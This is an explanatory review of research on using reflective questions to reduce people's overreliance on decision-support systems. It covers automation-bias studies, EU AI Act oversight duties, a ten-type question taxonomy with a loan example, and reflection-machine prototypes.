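# Reflective questions as a remedy for overreliance on decision-support systems

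## What is overreliance, and why answer it with questions?

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that gives a person a recommendation or prediction but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such systems to choose a diagnosis or treatment, and banks use them to judge loan applications. The advice is sometimes wrong, and people often accept it anyway. One proposed remedy is to have the system present questions before the person decides, such as what evidence counts against a diagnosis or what patient information the system may lack. These reflective questions prompt the person to think but don't suggest an answer.

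A radiologist reading a mammogram assigns it a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious the image looks. If the screen already shows a wrong category, apparently suggested by a new AI product, the radiologist may enter it anyway. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, in an experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The drops are striking, but these percentages do not carry over to hospitals, because the experiment used no real AI product, and a product in clinical use hopefully errs less often than 12 times in 40.

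Overreliance is accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting its advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong. These terms describe what a person does in a given case, whereas automation bias is a tendency to defer to automated output without checking it. Researchers first described this tendency in aviation. Automation bias leads to overreliance, but a person can also overrely without it, by checking the advice carefully and missing the error.

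Reliance also differs from trust. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) treat trust as the willingness to rely on a system and overreliance as behaviour that may follow from too much trust. Overreliance may also have other causes, since someone who has little trust in a system can accept its advice by mistake, or because it is convenient to have something else to blame. A drop in trust on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that overreliance has fallen.

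If the radiologist would have picked the same wrong category alone, accepting the wrong advice changed nothing. For this reason, *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. It counts negative consultations, in which a person gives up a correct first judgement for wrong advice. In a positive consultation, a person corrects a wrong first judgement by following right advice.

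### Trained people still accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether people still over-rely on AI systems after learning what those systems can and cannot do. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning.

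Physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which was optional. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points.

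The model in this trial is old, but that matters little because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that the trial had no group without AI advice, so the gap between the two groups could have two causes. The advice presumably harmed some diagnoses in the second group by leading physicians to drop a correct answer for a wrong suggestion. Other physicians may have been heading for a wrong diagnosis already, in which case the advice did no harm and they only lacked the correct suggestion that helped their colleagues.

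In face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, wrong advice makes people less accurate than no advice at all, according to research reviewed in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports its own three experiments, which used a system that was right in 92.5% of cases, or three errors in every 40 pairs of faces. The researchers varied when people saw the advice: alongside the faces, only on request, or only after a first decision that contradicted the system. People who saw the advice after such a disagreement were less likely to follow it, including when it was right, and were more confident when they rejected wrong advice. The timing made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three experiments.

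In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, summarise this as showing that accuracy generally falls when people use a decision-support system, which is a different and stronger claim. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 70% of cases, the system in 90%, and the doctor with the system in 80%. The pair does worse than the system alone, but the doctor's accuracy has risen by ten percentage points.

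The example also shows that the shortfall need not come from overreliance. A doctor who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%, so this one must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. Overreliance explains the shortfall when the person is more accurate than the system but does worse by following its advice. The meta-analysis is good evidence that people are poor at sorting right advice from wrong, but it doesn't show whether they rely on advice too much or too little.

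### What European law requires

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, the EU's AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias appears in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply the systems in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, and to disregard, override or reverse it (*Article 14*, European Commission's consolidated text).

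Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this duty requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, not to prevent it. The duty falls on the provider alone, although the bias has causes that no provider controls, such as the motivation of the staff and the organisation they work in. The organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to assign oversight to competent people. Enforcement will also be hard, because nobody can establish the correct outcome for many decisions, and without it one can hardly prove that an overseer deferred too much.

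Awareness alone is also a doubtful safeguard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, more preparation than most overseers are likely to get, and wrong advice still made their performance much worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment and creditworthiness as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. A system already on the market before its date must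 comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The article does not specify how to keep people aware, so either a warning label or a question might be enough. Fischer and colleagues present their work on questions partly as a way to support the oversight the Act requires.

### Why explanations often fail

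Designers have more commonly tried explanations. One widespread type is the feature contribution, which states how much each input raised or lowered a prediction, such as how much a car's mileage lowered its estimated price and its brand raised it. The hope is that people will notice when the system has relied on something irrelevant and reject its advice. Matschak and colleagues describe two ways this could work. The extra information takes effort to digest, which slows people down. It may also reveal that the system gave the inputs different weights than the person did, which is a good reason to look again.

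Kokje and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations improved performance, others in which they made no difference, and others in which overreliance increased. Explanations may fail to help because people lack the time or knowledge to work through them. The mere presence of an explanation can also raise trust, whatever it contains, and Fischer and colleagues add that numbers in particular give a false sense of objectivity. The explanation may also be inaccurate, since the usual techniques only approximate what a complex model does.

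Explanations also don't match what professionals want to know. Fischer and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study who worked on clinical systems and felt that such explanations amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The participant thought doctors already know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything around the decision.

Matschak and colleagues found that explaining a system's advice can both help and harm its users. Their 200 online participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from a model that was normally about 98% accurate. The researchers altered some of the model's inputs to produce clear errors. About half the participants saw how much each feature contributed to the advice, and the rest saw only the advice. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency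 was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the system's competence and a stronger feeling that the system was responsible for the outcome, both of which led to more of these switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from wrong to right.

The experiment assigned only the explanations at random. Participants reported their trust and sense of responsibility in a survey after the twelve tasks, so the causal order in the statistical model is partly an assumption. People may have reported more trust because they had often followed the advice. The finding about responsibility still matters, because if a person feels that the system is responsible for the decision, a clearer account of how the system reached it is unlikely to make them check harder.

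Fluent written explanations, which language models now produce for almost anything, may also discourage people from checking the evidence. Warren and colleagues gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them open the documents the verdicts were based on. Participants found these documents the most useful source of information in every condition. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Those who trusted the system more, and so most needed to check its verdicts, tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents.

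Expertise offers some protection against overreliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to test their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it. But physicians also became more deferential when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view.

### From a question to a better decision

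When a system explains its advice, the person only has to find its reasons plausible, whereas a question requires the person to supply the reasons. Fischer and colleagues give the example "The patient has the flu because of a headache," which is easy to accept as a statement. Its weakness is obvious when it becomes the question "Does it follow from a headache that the patient has the flu?" In an experiment they cite, people judged the logic of such claims better when they read them as questions.

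Fischer and colleagues belong to a group that has proposed building this into a component of its own, a reflection machine, which asks the decision-maker reflective questions alongside or instead of explanations. The reasoning behind it runs in steps:

1. The system asks a question about the case, the advice or the person's own assumptions.
2. The question sets off reflection.
3. Reflection raises cognitive engagement, the mental effort that a person puts into understanding, analysing and evaluating the information for a decision.
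4. The engaged person examines the advice more closely and notices more of its errors.
5. The person rejects more of the wrong advice and goes on accepting the right advice.

The American philosopher John Dewey defined reflection as the "active, persistent, and careful consideration" of a belief or supposed knowledge, in light of what supports it and what follows from it. People can reflect before, during or after a decision. A remedy for overreliance needs reflection during the decision, because a doctor who reflects after treatment has begun may learn from a mistake but has already made it.

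The third step rests on a distinction psychologists make between two ways of thinking. System 1 is quick and automatic, and produces an answer by recognising a familiar pattern. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and takes effort. On this account, automation bias comes largely from System 1, as the person sees advice that looks reasonable and moves on to the next case. A question is meant to interrupt that process. In this it resembles cognitive forcing, which is any step imposed at decision time to interrupt a quick judgement, such as a delay or a required first answer, but a question also gives the person something specific to think about.

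Fischer and colleagues suggest a second way questions could have this effect. Questions encourage people to think for themselves, which can raise their confidence in their own decisions, and with it their motivation to engage. However, people who are more confident in their own judgement may also be more willing to overrule a system when it is right.

Each step needs its own evidence, because any one can fail even when the others succeed. A busy doctor can type "yes" under a question without reflecting, and another may reflect at length on a point unrelated to the error. Someone who lacks the knowledge to tell a right recommendation from a wrong one can think hard and still get it wrong, or come up with new reasons to accept bad advice. Closer scrutiny may also make people reluctant to accept any advice, which is roughly what happened when Kokje and colleagues held advice back until after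 a disagreement.

The strongest evidence that Fischer and colleagues cite comes from studies in which reflection improved strategic decisions and diagnostic accuracy. These studies offer little evidence on whether a question on a screen prompts people to reflect, or whether reflecting makes them better at telling wrong advice from right. Fischer and colleagues discussed their classification of questions with two medical and three educational researchers, who thought it relevant, but left testing its effect on decisions to later work.

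## What can a reflective question be about?

Designers of systems that ask reflective questions must decide what the questions should be about. A general question such as "Are you sure?" gives a doctor nothing in particular to examine. Fischer and colleagues therefore propose ten types of question, each about a different part of a decision made with a system's advice. They drew on a teachers' guide to Socratic questioning, a collection of questions that people ask about AI systems, and a classification of learning objectives. Their main example is a doctor using a decision-support system to choose between treatments with uncertain outcomes.

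### Socratic questioning

Socratic questioning takes its name from the Greek philosopher Socrates, who examined people's beliefs by questioning them. Paul and Elder (2016), in *The Thinker's Guide to the Art of Socratic Questioning*, describe it as disciplined questioning that can uncover assumptions, analyse concepts and separate what people know from what they don't. They divide thinking into eight elements, and give teachers sample questions for each:

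- Purpose: "What are we trying to accomplish here?"
- Question at issue: "What questions might we be failing to ask that we should be asking?"
- Information: "How do we know this information is accurate?"
- Interpretation and inference: "Is there an alternative plausible conclusion?"
- Concepts: "What is the main idea you are using in your reasoning?"
- Assumptions: "What exactly are you taking for granted here?"
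- Implications and consequences: "If we do this, what is likely to happen as a result?"
- Point of view: "Is there another point of view we should consider?"

Paul and Elder divide thinking into parts because a bad conclusion often comes from a fault in one part, which is easier to find by asking about each part separately. They also list questions that test the quality of reasoning, such as whether a claim is clear, precise and relevant.

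In a classroom these questions form a conversation. Under the rules in Paul and Elder's 2006 edition, the teacher may only ask questions and should base each one on the last answer. In one discussion in the guide, a high-school teacher asks who deserved punishment for the Nazi death camps. A student answers that everyone who had something to do with the killings did. The teacher asks about a corporal who obeyed because his family was under threat, the officials who drew up the train timetables, and the people who stood in the street and watched. The student hesitates over the corporal but says the officials deserved punishment and the bystanders did not, and so has to work out what "something to do with" means.

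If a doctor answers "nothing" to a single on-screen question about what they are taking for granted, nobody is there to press the point. So the classroom studies that Fischer and colleagues cite in support of their approach may overstate what one question before a decision can achieve.

### Questions people ask about AI systems

The eight elements were meant for teachers and students, so they don't mention datasets or predictions. For these, Fischer and colleagues used a question bank from explainable AI, the field that develops ways to make AI systems understandable. Liao, Gruen and Miller built its first version in *Questioning the AI* (2020) by listing the available explanation techniques and working out which user questions each could answer. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know. Of the 170 user questions from the interviews,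 124 fitted the existing categories. The researchers set aside 22 that applied only to particular products and grouped the remaining 24 into five new forms of question.

The bank now holds more than 50 questions in nine groups, which Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, set out. Six groups concern predictions:

- how the system makes them in general
- why it made this one
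- why it didn't make a different one
- what would have to change for it to make a different one
- what could change without altering this one
- what it would predict if a given input changed

The other three groups cover the system's performance, its training data and its output, including what a person can do with that output.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the questions in the bank come from designers at one company, who reported what they thought users wanted. The participant who complained that explanations amount to "take it or leave it" was a designer of a clinical product, not a doctor. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tested the bank with people using an AI system and found several recurring needs that it did not cover. Any taxonomy built on the bank may have the same gaps.

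### Turning explanations into questions

Fischer and colleagues merged the two sources with a procedure similar to affinity diagramming, in which designers group related notes. They started with Paul and Elder's elements and looked for the parts of a machine-assisted decision that matched each one. "Information", for instance, could mean the patient's data or the data used to train the system, and these became separate types. "Assumptions" became the decision-maker's assumptions and, in part, those built into the model.

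Some of the matches narrowed the original idea. For example, "point of view" became the preferences of the people the decision affects, such as the patient. Those are useful to ask about, but Paul and Elder's element also covers how someone who disagrees would see the case. None of the ten types is specifically about this, although a doctor about to accept wrong advice may need that perspective most.

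The merger settled what the questions could be about, but they also needed content from the case at hand. Liao and Varshney had already matched each group of user questions to techniques that could answer it. For example, feature contributions can show a user why the system made a prediction, while a counterfactual can show what would have to change by stating what the system would have predicted had an input been different. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) developed this into a method in which designers start from the user's question and choose a technique to answer it.

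Fischer and colleagues work in the opposite direction, turning what a technique reveals into a question for the user. Suppose a system recommends back surgery, and the feature contributions show that the patient's pain score contributed most to the recommendation. A designer can then have the system ask, "Does it follow from the pain score that this patient needs surgery?" The question can also be about the input alone, as in "How relevant is the pain score for this patient?"

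A feature contribution shows that the pain score influenced the model, but only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether it should influence the treatment. Asking a question leaves that judgement to the doctor. But if the explanation technique picks out the wrong input, the question will misdirect the doctor's attention. Fischer and colleagues note that two techniques may rank the inputs differently, and suggest using the disagreement to ask which of two inputs matters more.

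The third source, Bloom's taxonomy, played a minor part. It sorts learning objectives by the kind of thinking they require. Krathwohl (2002) explains in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* that the original six categories ran from simple to complex and were assumed to build on one another. The revised levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Fischer and colleagues recommend questions at the upper three levels, which they regard as parts of critical thinking. Analysing means breaking information into parts and working out how they connect. Evaluating means judging whether information is sound and appropriate, and creating means combining it in a new way or coming up with other hypotheses.

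Their own sample questions don't always follow this advice. Some ask only for a fact, such as when a patient had an earlier operation or how large the training dataset is. Such questions may still be useful, because a fact alone is sometimes enough to show that the system's advice is wrong.

### The ten types

The sample questions below come from the medical examples of Fischer and colleagues. Letters such as *x* and *y* stand for details of the case.

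| Type | Aim | Information needed | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case information | Check that the data on this case is reliable and complete, and put it in context | The input data and a record of how it was collected | "Does the data adequately represent the patient's situation?" |
| Relevance of data | Judge whether the data supports the recommendation in this case | Feature contributions | "What is the likelihood that symptom *x* is coming from condition *y*?" |
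| Dataset | Judge whether the training data represents the problem well | The training data and its documentation | "Is it important that the data was collected more than 5 years ago?" |
| Causal structure of the recommendation | Judge whether the recommendation follows from the data | Feature contributions and counterfactuals | "Does diagnosis *y* follow from symptom *x*?" |
| Alternatives to the recommendation | Consider other possible diagnoses or actions | Context, such as other diagnoses that fit, and counterfactuals | "Is the alternative easy to reject?" |
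| Assumptions of the decision-maker | Bring unstated assumptions and possible biases into the open | General questions, known cognitive biases and the person's confidence | "What are you taking for granted?" |
| Stakeholder preferences | Take account of what the people affected want or need | General questions and the preferences themselves | "Does the patient have strong preferences for treatment *y*?" |
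| Consequences of the decision | Anticipate side effects and trade-offs, and plan for them | The documented limitations of the model | "Are there any unintended consequences of treatment *y*?" |
| Change interventions | Look for feasible steps that would make a desired outcome more likely | Counterfactuals and tests that vary one input | "Is it possible to reduce *x*, so that *y* becomes more likely?" |
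| Model behaviour | Examine the rules and thresholds built into the model | The points at which the output changes, and the model's documentation | "Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were 5 years older?" |

Questions about case information are needed because data leaves out context. A patient's record may give the number of earlier spinal operations, but not when they took place or on which part of the spine, and both can affect whether another operation will work. Other questions are about the dataset used to train the system rather than the single case. Fischer and colleagues point out that cardiovascular disease has different symptoms in women and men, yet most of the training data comes from men, so systems often misdiagnose women. A doctor who knows this has a reason to doubt the advice for a female patient even if her record is complete and accurate.

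Change interventions are easy to confuse with counterfactuals. A counterfactual might state that the system would have recommended surgery if the patient had not smoked. The corresponding question about a change intervention is whether the patient could stop smoking first, which might make the surgery more likely to succeed. Some counterfactuals lead to useless questions, such as whether the patient could become younger, but these counterfactuals can still reveal something about the model. For example, if the system changes its recommendation at age 50 and the patient is 48, the doctor has good reason to look at the case again.

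### A refused loan

An invented case shows how the types work outside medicine. A self-employed caterer asks a bank for €20,000 to buy a refrigerated van. The bank's system estimates a 12% chance that the caterer will default, and advises refusal because the limit is 10%. Its estimate for the average applicant is 7%. For the caterer, a 40% fall in income last year added four percentage points, four recent applications for credit added three, and six years without a missed payment subtracted two.

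The advice is wrong. The caterer's income fell because of six months off work after an operation and has since returned to its old level, but the system has only the yearly total. With the current income, the system would estimate about 8% and advise approval.

A question about case information would be the quickest way to find the error. If the officer has to answer "Does last year's income reflect what the applicant earns now?", the obvious step is to ask the caterer. A question about causal structure, such as "Does it follow from last year's lower income that the applicant will miss payments over the next five years?", might also lead the officer to the error. But the officer could answer it from general experience, without finding out why the income fell.

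A question about the relevance of data could be how much the credit applications matter for this caterer. The applications might turn out to be four requests for the same van loan, made to compare offers. That would be a reason to approve the loan, but the officer would still be wrong about the caterer's income.

The two types that look for other courses of action also work well here. For alternatives, the system could ask whether a smaller loan, or one secured on the van, would be acceptable. For change interventions, it could ask whether a deposit would make repayment more likely. Questions about change interventions need care in lending, because a change can lower the estimated risk without lowering the actual risk. For example, the caterer could wait until the credit applications are too old to count, and the estimate would fall even though the caterer was no more able to repay.

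A question about model behaviour might be whether being two percentage points above the limit justifies refusal. This should at least discourage the officer from treating 12% and 40% alike. A question about assumptions could be "What are you taking for granted about people who work for themselves?" This question carries over unchanged and needs nothing from the system, but it relies on the officer to recognise and admit a prejudice.

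The officer can consider what refusal would do to the caterer's business and what a default would cost the bank. These consequences are harder to judge than those in medicine, because a bank rarely learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, while a doctor often sees how a patient fares after treatment. An officer who asks what happened in similar cases will therefore hear mostly about the loans that went wrong.

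Questions about stakeholder preferences and the dataset fit lending least well. A patient's wishes are a reason for or against a treatment, but the caterer's wish for the loan is no evidence that the caterer can repay it. Preferences help only with the terms, such as lower monthly payments over a longer period. A question about the dataset might be, "Few of these loans went to self-employed people. Does the data represent this applicant?" The question is sensible, but a loan officer probably can't answer it. A doctor may know how symptoms differ between men and women, but few loan officers know how a model's errors differ between employees and the self-employed.

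The example also shows why choosing a question is so hard. The question about income is the best of the ten only because the income figure is misleading. If the system could detect this, it would be better to correct the figure than to ask about it. When the system can't locate its error, it must either ask about many things or guess.

### Can people tell the types apart?

The types overlap. For example, a question about whether a diagnosis follows from a symptom can easily become one about whether the symptom was recorded correctly. In the list of sample questions for teachers, "Does the recommended exercise contribute to the learning goal?" appears under both causal structure and consequences. Fischer and colleagues do not regard the overlap as a problem. They think it shows how the parts of a decision are connected and can help designers word their questions more precisely.

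This is a fair reply if the taxonomy serves as a checklist for writing questions, since it does no harm if two headings lead to the same good question. But an experiment might find that questions about causal structure reduce overreliance and questions about consequences do not. If researchers disagreed about which questions belonged in which category, nobody could repeat the experiment or apply its result. One author drafted the taxonomy and all four discussed its boundaries, but they did not test whether people working independently would classify the same questions the same way.

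Ang, Gollapalli and Ng (2023) did run such a test in *Socratic Question Generation*, using a coarser scheme. It has five types of Socratic question, which ask for clarification or probe assumptions, reasons and evidence, implications, or alternative viewpoints, and a sixth category for everything else. The scheme stays close to an older list by Richard Paul, in which the sixth category was questions about the question itself. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces Paul's list and describes Paul and Elder's later version as more generic.

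Ang and colleagues took their questions from a Reddit forum where people post opinions they are willing to reconsider. Three paid workers sorted each of 3,600 questions by type, and at least two of them agreed on 3,169, or 88%. Random choices among six equally likely types would have produced this level of agreement on about 44% of questions. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.725. That is good, but agreement was fairly easy to reach because the researchers had picked the questions partly by stock phrases associated with each type, and the workers had passed a qualifying test that most applicants failed.

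The ten types would probably score lower than the coarser types. A person can often recognise the coarser types from the wording alone, since "Why do you assume...?" is clearly about an assumption. When Ang and colleagues trained software to sort the questions, it did almost as well without seeing the post that each question responded to. But a person has to know what role the data plays in the recommendation to tell whether a question concerns the relevance of data or the causal structure.

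The finer distinctions still help when writing questions. In the six-way scheme, questions about case information, relevance, the dataset and causal structure would mostly count as probing reasons and evidence. A designer with only that category might ask the loan officer "How do you know that the applicant won't repay?", and the officer could point to the system's estimate. A designer using the ten types would more naturally ask about the income figure, and the officer couldn't answer that by pointing to the estimate. For studies that count and compare questions, the six-way scheme is safer until someone has tested the finer one.

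### What the types leave out

All but two of the ten types, the decision-maker's assumptions and stakeholder preferences, rely at least partly on the system's data, its model or documentation about them. One of the medical experts pointed out that this makes it hard to ask about something the dataset does not contain. Fischer and colleagues accept that their taxonomy leans towards data, and attribute this to the question bank. To compensate, they suggest that a system could ask generally whether the person has considered all the relevant information, or name a factor known to matter but missing from the data, such as a patient's body mass index.

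The second remedy is much better than the first, because a named factor gives the doctor something to look up. But somebody has to list the factors in advance, and no list will include the caterer's operation. This is a serious limitation, because a person can add most to a system's advice by supplying information the system lacks.

The taxonomy also has no separate type for the system's performance, although the question bank does. Fischer and colleagues left it out because they think developers and regulators should test a system before anyone uses it, and that passing this responsibility to the user would be unfair. A doctor can't audit a model between patients, but a doctor who must decide how far to rely on a recommendation needs to know how often such recommendations are wrong. Liao and Varshney report that, in several studies, showing how uncertain a prediction was did more to encourage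 appropriate reliance than explaining the prediction. Performance is also hard to avoid in practice, since one of the sample questions on model behaviour asks whether the doctor has considered that the model errs in one case out of ten.

Clarification is missing as well, although it is the first type in the scheme of Ang and colleagues. The loan officer might need to know whether "default" means one late payment or a loan that the bank has written off. Liao and colleagues also heard of users who asked what a term meant, and had to put these questions outside their original categories.

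### What the experts said

Fischer and colleagues sent the ten types to an orthopaedic surgeon and a senior orthopaedic researcher, who both thought the list was complete. The team then refined the descriptions, without adding or removing a type, and discussed the result with each expert in a separate half-hour meeting. The experts expected questions to help doctors re-examine their first impressions, especially after a day of similar patients or when the system's display has suggested an answer. They also warned that questions should help rather than irritate, and that their usefulness would depend on the situation.

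To see whether the types would work in another field, the authors spoke informally to three education researchers, one of whom also teaches at a primary school. They described dashboards that track pupils' progress and recommend exercises. One said that teachers feel they should be more critical of these systems but don't know how. The authors later presented the taxonomy and sample questions to a research group, with 12 people present. One attendee said the sample questions were very close to those teachers already ask themselves.

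That remark suggests that the questions are realistic, but a teacher who already asks them gains little from a system that asks them again. The same person thought the taxonomy could show which questions teachers leave out, which seems the more promising use.

This feedback is weak evidence that the ten types are complete. The two medical experts were already working with the authors, and people asked what is missing from a sensible list will often answer that nothing is. A better test would be to collect cases in which doctors accepted wrong advice, work out what question might have exposed each error, and see whether that question fits one of the ten types. The feedback does make it plausible that the types mean something to people in both fields.

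### Choosing between the types

The taxonomy does not rank the types by how much they help, because nobody has measured this. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed ranked the groups in the question bank, often putting explanations of a particular prediction at the top and performance at the bottom. They recalled only three user questions about counterfactuals. But they were ranking what users wanted to know, which may differ from what would make users notice an error, because people who trust a system too much are unlikely to ask for reasons to doubt it.

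Without a ranking, the cautious choice would be to ask all ten questions every time, which few doctors or loan officers would tolerate. Fischer and colleagues reply that some effort is unavoidable, and quote Dewey's view that reflection requires a person to "endure suspense and to undergo the trouble of searching". They also accept that designers must balance the effort against the benefit. Dewey's point does not justify the effort spent on a useless question. Other designers have set explicit rules for choosing questions. The writing tutor in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), for example, drafts several questions about a student's essay and picks one, giving priority to questions that address a weakness already found in the text.

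The wording of a question can also push people towards an answer. "Does it follow from last year's lower income that the applicant will miss payments?" suggests that the answer is no. That helps the caterer, but if the income had fallen because the business had lost its largest customer, the same question might lead the officer to reject good advice, replacing overreliance with underreliance. "Does last year's income reflect what the applicant earns now?" is safer, because the answer depends on what the officer finds out.

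Fischer and colleagues recognise that questions can lead people to a bad decision. They advise against having language models write the questions, because the results may be irrelevant or unreliable, and recommend that designers work with experts in the field. Experts should produce more relevant questions, but they can also write leading ones. One of Fischer and colleagues' own templates, "Does *y* follow from *x*?", casts doubt on every recommendation, whether right or wrong.

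## How does a system produce a question for a particular case?

A system that can't locate its own errors needs another sign that a case deserves a second look. The first reflection machine looked for facts that did not fit the person's decision. Later designs vary the prediction model's inputs or have a language model turn an explanation into a question.

### Questions that argue against the decision

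*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes a decision-support system as thinking "for" the person and a reflection machine as thinking "against" them. The reflection machine raises whatever counts against the decision the person is about to make. The first working prototype dates from 2022 and grew out of a thesis by Niels Cornelissen.

In this prototype the DSS gives its advice, the person decides, the machine asks one question about the decision, and the person can then keep or change it. Imagine that a family doctor sees a child with stomach pain, and the DSS suggests winter flu. The doctor agrees. The machine has five modules that can supply a question:

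- The first control module always asks "Are you sure?"
- The second control module asks about something specific to the case, such as whether the child is teething, without working out whether it matters.
- The correctness module compares the doctor's diagnosis with the one from the DSS and asks about a difference between them.
- The consistency module compares the doctor's diagnosis with the symptoms. It might ask about the lack of a fever, which is unusual in flu.
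- The differential module looks for a rival diagnosis. If that were child abuse, it might ask whether anyone has checked for bruises.

To choose a question, the machine uses a table of how strongly each symptom is linked to each diagnosis, with values up to 1 for a strong link and 0 for an unknown one. In the description of the patient, a symptom known to be absent gets a negative value, down to −1. The consistency module takes each symptom with a known link to the doctor's diagnosis and measures the difference between the two values. It then calculates its confidence in the diagnosis:

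confidence = 1 − (sum of the differences) ÷ (2 × number of symptoms compared)

The 2 is there because no difference can be larger than 2. Suppose the table links flu to fever (0.8), headache (0.6) and stomach pain (0.3). The child has no fever (−0.8), a headache (0.5) and severe stomach pain (0.9). The differences are 1.6, 0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 2.3, so the confidence is 1 − 2.3 ÷ (2 × 3), or about 62%.

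The machine then adjusts this figure for each symptom, giving lower scores to symptoms with larger differences. Here fever scores lowest. If its score is below 25%, the chance of guessing the right answer out of four, the machine would display a question about whether the doctor had considered that the child has no fever. Otherwise it would display "Are you sure?"

The designers tested this on two medical and two legal cases with four possible answers each. They had no real data on how often symptoms and diagnoses go together, so they filled the table with random values and repeated the test 50 times. About nine-tenths of the consistency module's scores fell below 25%, compared with a fifth of the correctness module's. These scores are weak evidence of the questions' quality, because each case description contained evidence for all four answers, so any answer would conflict with some of it.

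The correctness module has a more serious flaw as a remedy for overreliance, because it produces a question only when the doctor disagrees with the DSS, and that question may push the doctor towards the system's advice. When the doctor accepts the advice, the two diagnoses are identical and the confidence is 100%, so the module produces no question. The differential module should fill this gap, but the prototype used the DSS's diagnosis instead of working out a rival one. So when a doctor accepts wrong advice, only the consistency module can find a conflict to ask about. The designers recognised that their questions might steer people towards the system's answer. Their main aim was to involve people more in the decision, and they treated its accuracy as a separate matter.

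Van Eerdt (2021) had already tried the idea on students in *Falsification machines in medical decision making*, using questions written in advance. In the medical case, each question pointed to a symptom that did not belong to the illness the student had chosen. Eight medical students and twelve other students finished the questionnaire. None of the medical students changed an answer after a question, and the others made three changes in total. Van Eerdt says the group was far too small to support a conclusion. The cases also had no correct answer, so a change could not count as an improvement.

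Van Eerdt also lists eight modules from Cornelissen's thesis, most of which are not in the prototype. They include checking for dangerous combinations of medicines, suggesting further tests, and comparing the patient with earlier cases. Suggesting further tests looks the most useful against overreliance, because a test can provide information that neither the doctor nor the DSS has.

### Weak, opposing and missing evidence

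Haselager and colleagues used a similar idea in their plan for a reflection machine for chronic low back pain. Doctors find the cause in only 10–15% of cases and disagree about treatment. The Nijmegen decision tool, a DSS, uses patients' questionnaire answers to predict how they will be doing a year after treatment. It compares surgery, a combined physical and psychological programme, and no specialist treatment.

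The planned machine would look for the weakest evidence for the decision the doctor has accepted, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation. This missing evidence would often be the result of a test that nobody has done.

Haselager and colleagues illustrate the need with a 40-year-old man who had been in pain for over a year. The pain spread to both legs after he walked 500 metres and went away when he rested. He tended to lean forward and found walking downhill harder than uphill. The tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to the combined programme, which did not relieve the pain. A physiotherapist there wondered whether he had spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the space around the nerves in the spine. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation he had no symptoms.

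In this case, the strongest evidence for surgery was the man's leg pain when walking, and the missing evidence was the scan. A question about either might have spared him a failed treatment, but the machine probably wouldn't have generated one. If the questionnaires don't record what happens when a patient walks downhill, a machine that uses only the tool's data can't generate a question about it. The physiotherapist recognised the pattern from medical knowledge that apparently wasn't built into the tool.

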